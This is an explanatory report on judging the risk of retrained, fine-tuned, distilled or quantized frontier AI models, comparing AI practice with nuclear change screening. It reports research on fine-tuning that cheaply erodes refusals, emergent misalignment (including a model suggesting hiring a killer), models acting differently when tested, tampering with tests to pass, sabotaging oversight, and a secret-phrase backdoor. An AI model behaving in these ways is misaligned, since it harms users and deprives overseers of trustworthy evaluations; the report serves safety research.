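# Assessing the risk of retrained and fine-tuned frontier AI models when it cannot be quantified

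## Why a changed model often has no risk estimate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing one, a developer normally reviews its risks. Testers try to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act against its operators' instructions. If the findings call for it, the developer adds safeguards to reduce harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Developers often retrain, extend and compress their models after release, and before each new version goes out, someone has to decide whether the old review still covers it.

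An engineer modifying a nuclear plant can estimate how much the change alters the chance of a serious accident. No accepted method produces such an estimate for an AI model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, found no consensus even on what counts as the state of the art. Decisions about changed models therefore rest on other kinds of reasoning, and judging that reasoning requires knowing exactly what is missing.

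### How developers build and change models

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer trains the model to predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the weights slightly after every batch of predictions in the direction that would have reduced the errors. After this first run, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer a question or decline a request. Post-training, meaning all training after the first run, turns it into a product. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a check scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Unlike an example, a score doesn't show the model how to do the task,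 so the model may succeed in a way nobody anticipated.

Developers can repeat any of these steps after release. They may continue the general training on newer text, or fine-tune the model again for law or medicine. They may distil it, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. The smaller model takes less computing power to run, but its weights are new and have not been tested. They may quantize the model, storing each weight at lower precision (for example, 4 bits instead of 16), which saves memory but can change its behaviour in unintended ways. They may also leave the weights unchanged and give the model a web browser, a terminal, longer working sessions or a new group of users. A changed model is one that differs from a reviewed model in any of these ways.

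An engineer can see what changed in ordinary software by comparing the old and new code line by line, but comparing a model's old and new weights gives no such insight. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers fit the weights to data and so lack a blueprint of the system's internal logic. Developers learn what a change did mostly by testing the changed model.

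Testers measure both capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it, and propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model may be able to write working malware but almost never do so unasked. Testers need strong tools, many attempts and sometimes extra training to bring out a model's full capability (this is called elicitation), and a large, realistic sample of ordinary use to measure its propensity. A change to the model can affect either one alone. A new tool may add capability without changing the model's habits, while in fine-tuning experiments, models' behaviour has shifted well outside the subject of the training examples.

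A hypothetical developer has a released assistant, version 1, that has been through a full review. Some months later, the developer adds a round of reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. In each task, the model gets a software project, a terminal and several hours, and its score depends on whether the project's tests pass at the end. The round uses 5% as much computation as the original training. The resulting model, version 2, is a better programmer, while the safeguards and users stay the same.

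The new version could be more dangerous in its capabilities or its propensities. Skill at long programming jobs overlaps with skill at breaking into systems, so training on the first may improve the second. A model rewarded for passing tests may also learn to tamper with the tests, or to press on past an obstacle where version 1 would have stopped and asked. Neither change is inevitable, and the 5% figure is little help in predicting them because it measures how much training took place, not what the model learned.

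### What a number would require

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Touzet and colleagues take this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words. They also cite an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick, who split risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. This split is useful because it ties each probability to a particular chain of events.

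To quantify how an update changes risk, the developer would need the probability of severe harm over some period with version 1 in use, the same probability with version 2 in use, and the error on both. People tend to forget the errors, which determine whether the comparison means anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best estimate for some catastrophe is 0.1% a year with version 1 and 0.2% with version 2, and that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The true risk could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% before the update and from 0.02% to 2% after it, so although the best estimate doubled, the update may have multiplied the risk by 200 or divided it by 50. The developer could narrow that range only with reason to think that the two errors run in the same direction.

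For real updates, even the best estimates are missing, partly because there is no record to fit them to. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody can check a risk model for AI catastrophes this way because, as Jackson and colleagues note, no such catastrophe has occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a risk model is right without observing the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. Lesser harms such as ordinary cybercrime do leave records, but the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not show whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI in their routine work, baseline figures for attacks without AI also become harder to collect.

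Developers have many test scores, but it is hard to estimate harm from them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) stresses that capability tests measure what a model can do, and that there is little guidance on using the results to estimate risk. Harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they target and which defences they have to get past. The scores themselves are also unreliable. Testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its eventual users will, and small differences in the wording of a prompt can change the result. If version 2 scores eight points higher than version 1 on a hacking test, part of the gain may come from the tester having become better at prompting.

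A general-purpose assistant also has no fixed list of uses, so analysts have to assess a few scenarios and leave out the rest. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded from this that many current methods yield something like a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it is close to the wrong quantity for approving a release, because approval depends on how bad things could be.

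### What 300 clean trials are worth

Direct testing may not avoid these problems. Suppose the developer gives version 2 300 coding tasks, checks after each whether the model did anything without permission, such as copying passwords it came across, and finds that it never did.

Let p be the true rate of such failures per task. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

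(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is about 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. (The quick version is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.)

An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate still allows up to 10,000 failures a day in an assistant that handles a million tasks a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need roughly three million trials without a failure, which is impractical when each task takes hours.

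The same test is poor at detecting change. If version 1 fails once in 10,000 tasks and version 2 fails ten times as often, once in 1,000, the chance that version 2 still completes 300 trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The developer would then see no failures, as it almost certainly did with version 1, and conclude that nothing had changed.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the use being assessed. Running thirty tasks ten times each does not produce 300 independent trials, because all 300 share whatever the thirty tasks have in common. Customers bring projects that no tester thought of. Attackers search for the one prompt that works, so the average failure rate is almost irrelevant to the risk they pose. Jackson and colleagues report that their participants were also concerned about evaluation awareness, in which a model picks up signs that it is being tested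 and behaves differently. The 1% is therefore a failure rate per task in situations like those tested. The trials provide no information about how many such failures would end in severe harm.

### Attempts to estimate the risk anyway

Some researchers think the field should still produce numbers and improve them. Touzet and colleagues, who make the general case, define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead step by step from a source of danger to a harm, together with estimating the likelihood and severity of each scenario. Numbers let a decision maker rank scenarios and weigh risks against benefits. An analyst can also use them to find the step at which AI helps an attacker most, and can revise them when new evidence arrives. The same paper warns against quantitative bias, the habit of giving a figure extra weight because it looks precise.

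The fullest attempt so far comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best-resourced states. They followed a six-step procedure that a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out in general form. Each model multiplies four factors:

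expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability of success is itself a product. The researchers split an attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attack fails if any stage fails. Writing s₁ to sₙ for success at each stage and B for the AI model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), they have

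P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Murray and colleagues first used threat reports and case studies to estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty from two collections of security problems, Cybench and BountyBench. They acknowledge that no data connect a score on these tasks to success in a real attack, so the connection rests on judgement. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to give estimates with ranges, in two rounds with a discussion between. Those estimates covered one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly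 drew random values from all the ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible annual damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. Even a modest update can matter, because the risk model multiplies the attacker's chances of success at each stage. If version 2 improved those chances by a tenth at each of five stages, the chance of completing the attack would rise by about 60%.

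Errors multiply too, so if each of the four main factors could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of sixteen. Murray and colleagues could compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts on only one scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

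Estimated damage even fell when attackers gained access to AI in two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, which is a defensible view. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and trimming the long upper tail of a skewed range lowers its average. This second effect is an artefact of the method, and it lowered the estimates further than the experts' reasoning alone would have. The study compared no AI with the best AI of 2025, presumably a far bigger step than the one from version 1 to version 2.

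### The case against the numbers

Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Other critics doubt that better data would solve the problem. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that general-purpose AI often creates severe uncertainty, in which people may be able to list the possible outcomes but cannot meaningfully assign them probabilities. For example, people will predictably try to trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but Zanotti and colleagues see no way to estimate how likely they are to succeed, or with what effect, before the model is in wide use. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and borrows the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. A probability calculation needs a complete list of outcomes, which is unavailable in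 these situations.

Most current risk models multiply their inputs as if they were independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. Static models also leave out how attackers and defenders react to each other. A profitable attack draws in more attackers, and heavy losses push victims to spend on defence. One could instead show experts the AI model and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly, allowing for these effects in their heads. But two experts may then picture quite different attacks, and readers can't see where their assumptions differ.

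Murray and colleagues publish specific numbers so that experts can find the exact input they disagree about, which is hardly possible with a verdict of "moderate risk". This is the modellers' best argument, and it seems a good reason to do the research. It does not answer Zanotti and colleagues' objection, because a model whose assumptions are all stated can still omit the scenario that matters. The objection about unforeseen events weakens claims about total risk more than claims about one well-understood kind of attack.

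Where data are scarce, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends placing likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact values. Bands better reflect how little is known, and they may be enough for a first review. They work less well for an update, because a change that triples the risk can leave it in the same band when each band spans a factor of ten.

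### Cyber risk, where the numbers are furthest along

Quantification is most advanced in cybersecurity, which has incident data, MITRE's shared catalogue of attack steps, and tests that somewhat resemble real attacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent catalogue exists for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, or loss of control, where an AI system escapes its operators' direction. If numbers could settle how risky version 2 is in any area, it would be cybersecurity, and they would be useful there because version 2 is a coding update.

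SaferAI's models take as input the hardest benchmark task that the AI can solve, and for BountyBench the researchers used five tasks of increasing difficulty. If version 2 is better than version 1 but still can't solve the next task, the estimated damage is the same for both. If it can solve that task, the estimate changes by the amount the experts attached to it, regardless of which AI model it is or how it gained the ability. An analyst could make these jumps less abrupt by spreading the score over several tasks, but that would require one more judgement.

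The risk models leave out much of what might have changed. They cover only misuse by people, so they would not count a new tendency in version 2 to take unauthorised actions on its own. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, on the grounds that determined users could get past safeguards in 2025. The estimate would therefore stay the same even if the extra training had weakened version 1's refusals. The models also omit how defenders might use AI in response. Together, their estimates do not give the total effect on cyber risk. Murray and colleagues accept that someone deciding on a release would want to know that total, but they had to narrow each scenario to make it tractable, and covering more of the field would take many more models.

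Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also do not normally include an estimate of how likely each harm is. The developer of version 2 has only better coding scores, 300 clean trials and a review of the model that version 2 will replace.

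## How retraining changes a model's behaviour and abilities

Small amounts of extra training have produced some very large changes in models' propensities, so the review of version 1 may not remain good evidence about version 2. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing how much a little extra training can change a model, and most of their experiments concern propensity.

### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

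Assistants refuse dangerous requests because their developers train them to, often on many thousands of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much further training undoes this. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

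| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.)

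Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Other examples, which trained the model to be obedient, contained nothing overtly harmful, and none of the filters that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, the kind of data a well-meaning developer would use. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to about 105 of 330 test requests, up from 18 before fine-tuning.

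Later studies found the same with other harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became easier to misuse after fine-tuning on school maths, sentiment classification or code. The choice of examples can matter more than their number. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes work in which examples with lists or mathematical formats were among the worst. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get past the models' refusals from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

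One likely reason is that safety training changes relatively little in a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer, where the model starts to either comply or refuse. If so, a small update could remove the refusal without removing the knowledge the model was withholding.

With every harmless dataset that Qi and colleagues tried, fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. An average refusal rate can hide this difference. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows formally that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a sizeable share of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests of every kind, and an update cuts that to 50% for one of twenty equally common kinds. The overall refusal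 rate falls only to about 96.6%, but half the requests of that one kind now succeed.

The amount of training has a less regular effect. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), resistance to attack kept falling as fine-tuning continued, even on maths and code, while accuracy on the new task kept rising. Qi and colleagues saw no such steady decline with more passes through Alpaca. They suspect that overtraining had also made the model worse at carrying out harmful requests. A model can look safe only because it has lost ability, which supports the claim in the title of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Good output quality doesn't show that a model is safe either. In *SPQR* (2025), a set of tests for image generators, quality often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning while harmful output returned.

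### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Refusal tests begin with a harmful request, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model could also go wrong on innocent questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. They later published a version of the study in *Nature*. According to laSexta's Spanish news report *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers contrary to its developer's aims, to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One such answer suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband consider hiring a killer. Pulzo's news report *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* puts the rate of misaligned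 answers at 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure overstates how common the effect was. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The controls are more persuasive than either figure. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on secure answers to coding tasks, or on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on the second control, which tests the role of intent. The amount of training cannot explain the difference, which seems to lie in what the examples implied about how the assistant treats its users.

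In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each request. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, repeating every run with three random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training), and tested the results on 44 prompts. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

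Version 2's extra training was reinforcement learning, so another of the team's experiments is a closer match. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields, including code. The model received scores rather than examples to copy, but it still became misaligned in many of the fields, and a copy without safety training became more so. In a preliminary study, the team also trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It showed 0% misalignment on the main test but became more inclined to deceive, invent facts and sabotage oversight. A developer who tested version 2 with only the usual questions could therefore miss the change its training is most likely to cause.

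### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million answers to find out how often training on insecure code has this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, and counted only the difference between the two, because any fine-tuning can do some harm. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds. Three more showed it with only one seed, so a developer who repeated the same training with the other seed could have reached the opposite conclusion. The low count gives developers of frontier models little reassurance, because the two open models that showed the effect consistently each had more than 200 billion weights, and susceptibility rose with size.

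Insecure code also seems to be a fairly weak trigger of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of Qwen3-32B that found none after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, using 168 prompts outside the subjects they were trained on and running each prompt eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Finding no misalignment after training on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that another kind won't cause it.

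Rates of a few per cent are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on merely odd tastes led to misaligned content in 5.88% of coherent answers for aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. Perhaps any unusual shift in the data can make a model slightly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment after training on correct synthetic advice, but mild misalignment and some incoherence after only 5 to 10 updates on ordinary human-written data. Without a control trained on comparable harmless data, nobody can tell whether a low rate is due to the harmful content.

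Refusal tests do not reliably detect emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues ran a standard jailbreak test, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, on their misaligned models and found no strong signal. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but treated harmful questions much as before. A developer therefore needs to test for both emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests.

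### Predicting where misbehaviour will appear

Wang and colleagues searched the models for the cause using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable theme. One feature, which responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters during its initial training. A villain is more likely than other characters to give bad answers, so training on bad answers strengthens the villain's role and, with it, the villain's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Adjusting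 single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the team traced those features to web texts about villains and domination.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before any fine-tuning, how close a model's internal representations of 822 prompts were to those of the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 (−1 would mean that one ordering was the exact reverse of the other). The pattern did not appear when the team simply instructed a model to play an evil character, and they reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to such a character. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

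The correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. The AI model's grades for the answers also correlated only moderately with a human's, at about 0.6. Still, there is good evidence that no single switch controls misalignment. One model trained on insecure code had an internal direction that marked misalignment, and removing that direction from another model, trained on bad medical advice, made the second model more misaligned. The adjustments by Wang and colleagues show that some features can cause misbehaviour, but they don't show that one feature explains every case.

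The finding about distance is more useful to someone reviewing an update because it suggests where to test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found broad but uneven misalignment that they could partly predict from a model's activity before fine-tuning. Both teams used narrow datasets already known to cause misalignment. Their methods predict where misalignment from such data will appear, which is easier than predicting whether an ordinary training round will cause any.

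### Whether more training repairs the damage

In some experiments, the repair took very little retraining. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 correct health answers instead reduced the score to 0.5%. But the repair was incomplete. After retraining, the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and on a wider set of tests some misbehaviour had not quite returned to its original level.

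Rao and colleagues tried the same with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternating between bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to realign the model, and another round of bad advice barely affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again after realigning it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that further harmless training also only partly restored good behaviour in models that take both images and text.

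Preventing the damage during training has had mixed success. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, about 20% to 22% of answers were rated most harmful, compared with 31.8% without the examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein got better results by stopping early. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found an earlier saved copy that had learnt at least 90% of the new task and showed no significant misalignment. Under hostile prompts, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as a control trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempt to penalise misaligned features during training, but the model had learnt to get around the penalty by the second pass through the data.

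A good retest may also miss damage that someone has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues built a model whose answers received the most harmful grade for 4.2% of plain requests and for 63.3% of the same requests with a secret phrase attached. Developers who let customers fine-tune their models have to consider this risk, whereas version 2's developer controls its own training.

### What post-training adds to a model's abilities

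Capability can also grow quickly at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed fine-tuning, tools, prompting and other improvements that developers make after the first training run. Test scores on different subjects are hard to compare, so the team converted each gain into computing power. If C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same improved score without the technique, then

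compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the techniques researchers could measure had a gain above 5, and several exceeded 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer, for example, is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1% of its original training compute.

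Other gains required little or no extra training. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth a factor of more than 9 on many tests, at about ten times the running cost. Generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best with a separately trained checker was worth more than 26, at about 200 times the running cost. A user with a larger budget can therefore get more out of the same weights than a reviewer did with a smaller one. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for this reason, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. (OpenAI has even fine-tuned a model towards dangerous skills on purpose, to see how far an attacker could take it.)

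Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single one. The gains are often narrow. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human instructions and preferences, showed a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The review predates models trained to reason at length, and current products already include many of the techniques it covers, so a developer could not expect to get the same gains again. The figures still show that the amount of compute a change uses is a poor guide to its effect. If version 2's developer had used its extra 5% to continue the original training, total compute would have increased by a factor of 1.05. Many of the surveyed techniques were worth increasing training compute by a factor of 5 or more, and they used 1% of the original compute or less.

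### Distilled and compressed models

Distillation can also raise a model's ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, while using about 2.5% of the original training compute. The small model's safety is harder to predict. If the larger model's outputs contain few refusals, the small model has few examples from which to learn to refuse.

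A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs may also acquire habits that nobody can see in the training data. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes research in which models picked up another model's fondness for owls, or its violent tendencies, although the training data contained no reference to violence and a filter for violent text would have removed nothing. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which misalignment spread through distillation. A fault in the larger model is therefore a reason to check for it in the smaller one, but good behaviour in the larger model is weaker evidence that the smaller one will behave well.

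Faults can also pass between versions without distillation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent could rewrite a second agent's instructions. Some rigged test tasks led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions of the second agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

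Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. It uses no new examples, so results about training data don't directly apply to it. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and the changes are larger when fewer bits are used. They are unlikely to affect requests that the original model refuses by a wide margin, but they could change the response where refusing and complying were almost equally likely. Individual refusals could therefore change while the average score hardly moves. To find these changes, a developer can give both versions the same harmful requests and compare the answers one by one, running the quantized version at the precision customers will use.

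### What the developer can infer about version 2

Version 2 could differ greatly from version 1 even though it used only 5% more compute. Five updates to the weights, using ten harmful examples, were enough to make Llama-2-7b-Chat give the most harmful grade of answer to half of Qi and colleagues' requests. A large increase in compute is still a sensible reason for a new review, and some developers' policies treat it as one, but a small increase is not a good reason to skip the review.

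The number of examples is an equally poor guide to how retraining will change a model. Ten examples were enough to undo refusals, while training on 6,000 correct answers caused no emergent misalignment. The developer needs to know what the training data contained and how it affected the model's existing habits.

Version 2's developer wanted to improve the model's programming and used no harmful data. The experiments with correct answers suggest that this makes emergent misalignment less likely. But retraining can still have unintended effects. Fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened models' refusals many times, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered users. Version 2 may likewise have learnt to tamper with its tests.

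The developer should therefore read a sample of the rewarded attempts and look for tampering. Suppose 4% of those attempts passed because the model altered the tests. The results from Wang and colleagues don't show that this share is safe. In the mixtures they tried, misalignment appeared once 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were bad, but they warn that these figures are not a lower limit. The villain feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. These results also come from fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning the share can grow, so the developer should check whether tampering became more common during training.

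The 300 clean trials are useful because they used coding tasks close to the training, which is where Li and colleagues' results suggest looking first. But they tested only whether the model acted without permission, so they provide no evidence about its refusals or its honesty. The developer still has to repeat the harmful requests used to test version 1 and compare the results subject by subject, starting with malware. It also has to test separately for deception and for hacking ability, with the tools and working time that customers will have.

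## How nuclear power, railways and medical devices review changes they cannot quantify

Repeating every test after every update is expensive, so a developer that frequently updates its models needs a way to decide how much of the work to redo. Screening is a short first check to decide whether a change needs a full review, which is a complete new assessment of the model's risks and safeguards before release. If screening is too strict, every small correction waits for a full review, and if it is too lax, the developer may release a dangerous change after reviewing only the earlier model.

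Other industries have divided the work like this for years. US nuclear plants, European railways and makers of medical AI software have to change systems that someone has already judged safe, sometimes without reliable failure rates. This section starts with nuclear power because its regulator has had to decide what to accept when the new part is software.

### When a nuclear plant needs permission

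The operator of a US nuclear plant holds a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and describes the plant in a final safety analysis report. It covers what the safety equipment has to do, which accidents the designers considered, and the analyses showing that the plant would cope with them. The rule on changing the plant, 10 CFR 50.59, dates from 1962. In 1998 the commissioners directed the NRC's staff to revise it so that operators could, without needing NRC approval first, make changes that only minimally increase the probability or consequences of an accident.

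The NRC treats screening as a separate step, after a check that the rule applies and before the evaluation itself, although the rule does not use the word "screening". This step relies on the definition of a change in *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the eCFR, the federal government's online text of its regulations. A modification counts as a change only if it affects a function the design relies on, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an analysis showing that the equipment will perform it. Fitting a different pump to the emergency cooling system counts, but repainting the car park does not. The rule also covers running unchanged equipment outside the limits described in the safety report. A developer does something similar when it gives a model access to a terminal without changing its weights.

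If a modification does count as a change, the operator evaluates it in writing against eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, or alters the technical specifications in the licence, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC before going ahead. The right-hand column below lists a suggested counterpart to each criterion for version 2.

| The nuclear change would | Possible counterpart for version 2 |
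|---|---|
| 1. more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident already evaluated | A harm that version 1's review covered becomes more frequent |
| 2. more than minimally raise the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | A safeguard, such as a trained refusal, fails more often |
| 3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident | The same harm does more damage |
| 4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction | A failed safeguard exposes a more capable model |
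| 5. make a different type of accident possible | The model could cause a harm that the review did not cover |
| 6. make a malfunction with a different result possible | A safeguard could fail with effects that nobody considered |
| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The model passes a limit on dangerous ability that the review relied on |
| 8. depart from the safety report's method of evaluation | Testers measure version 2 differently from version 1 |

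A change that meets none of the criteria is not necessarily safe. RIS 2002-22, Supplement 1, the NRC's guidance on digital controls, describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, not a determination of safety (NRC, 2018). The operator's engineers must already have found the change acceptable in their own technical evaluation, and the eight criteria only determine whether the NRC must approve it as well. Screening an AI model has the same limit. If version 2 passed, the developer would know only that version 1's review still covered it, and any mistakes in that review would carry over.

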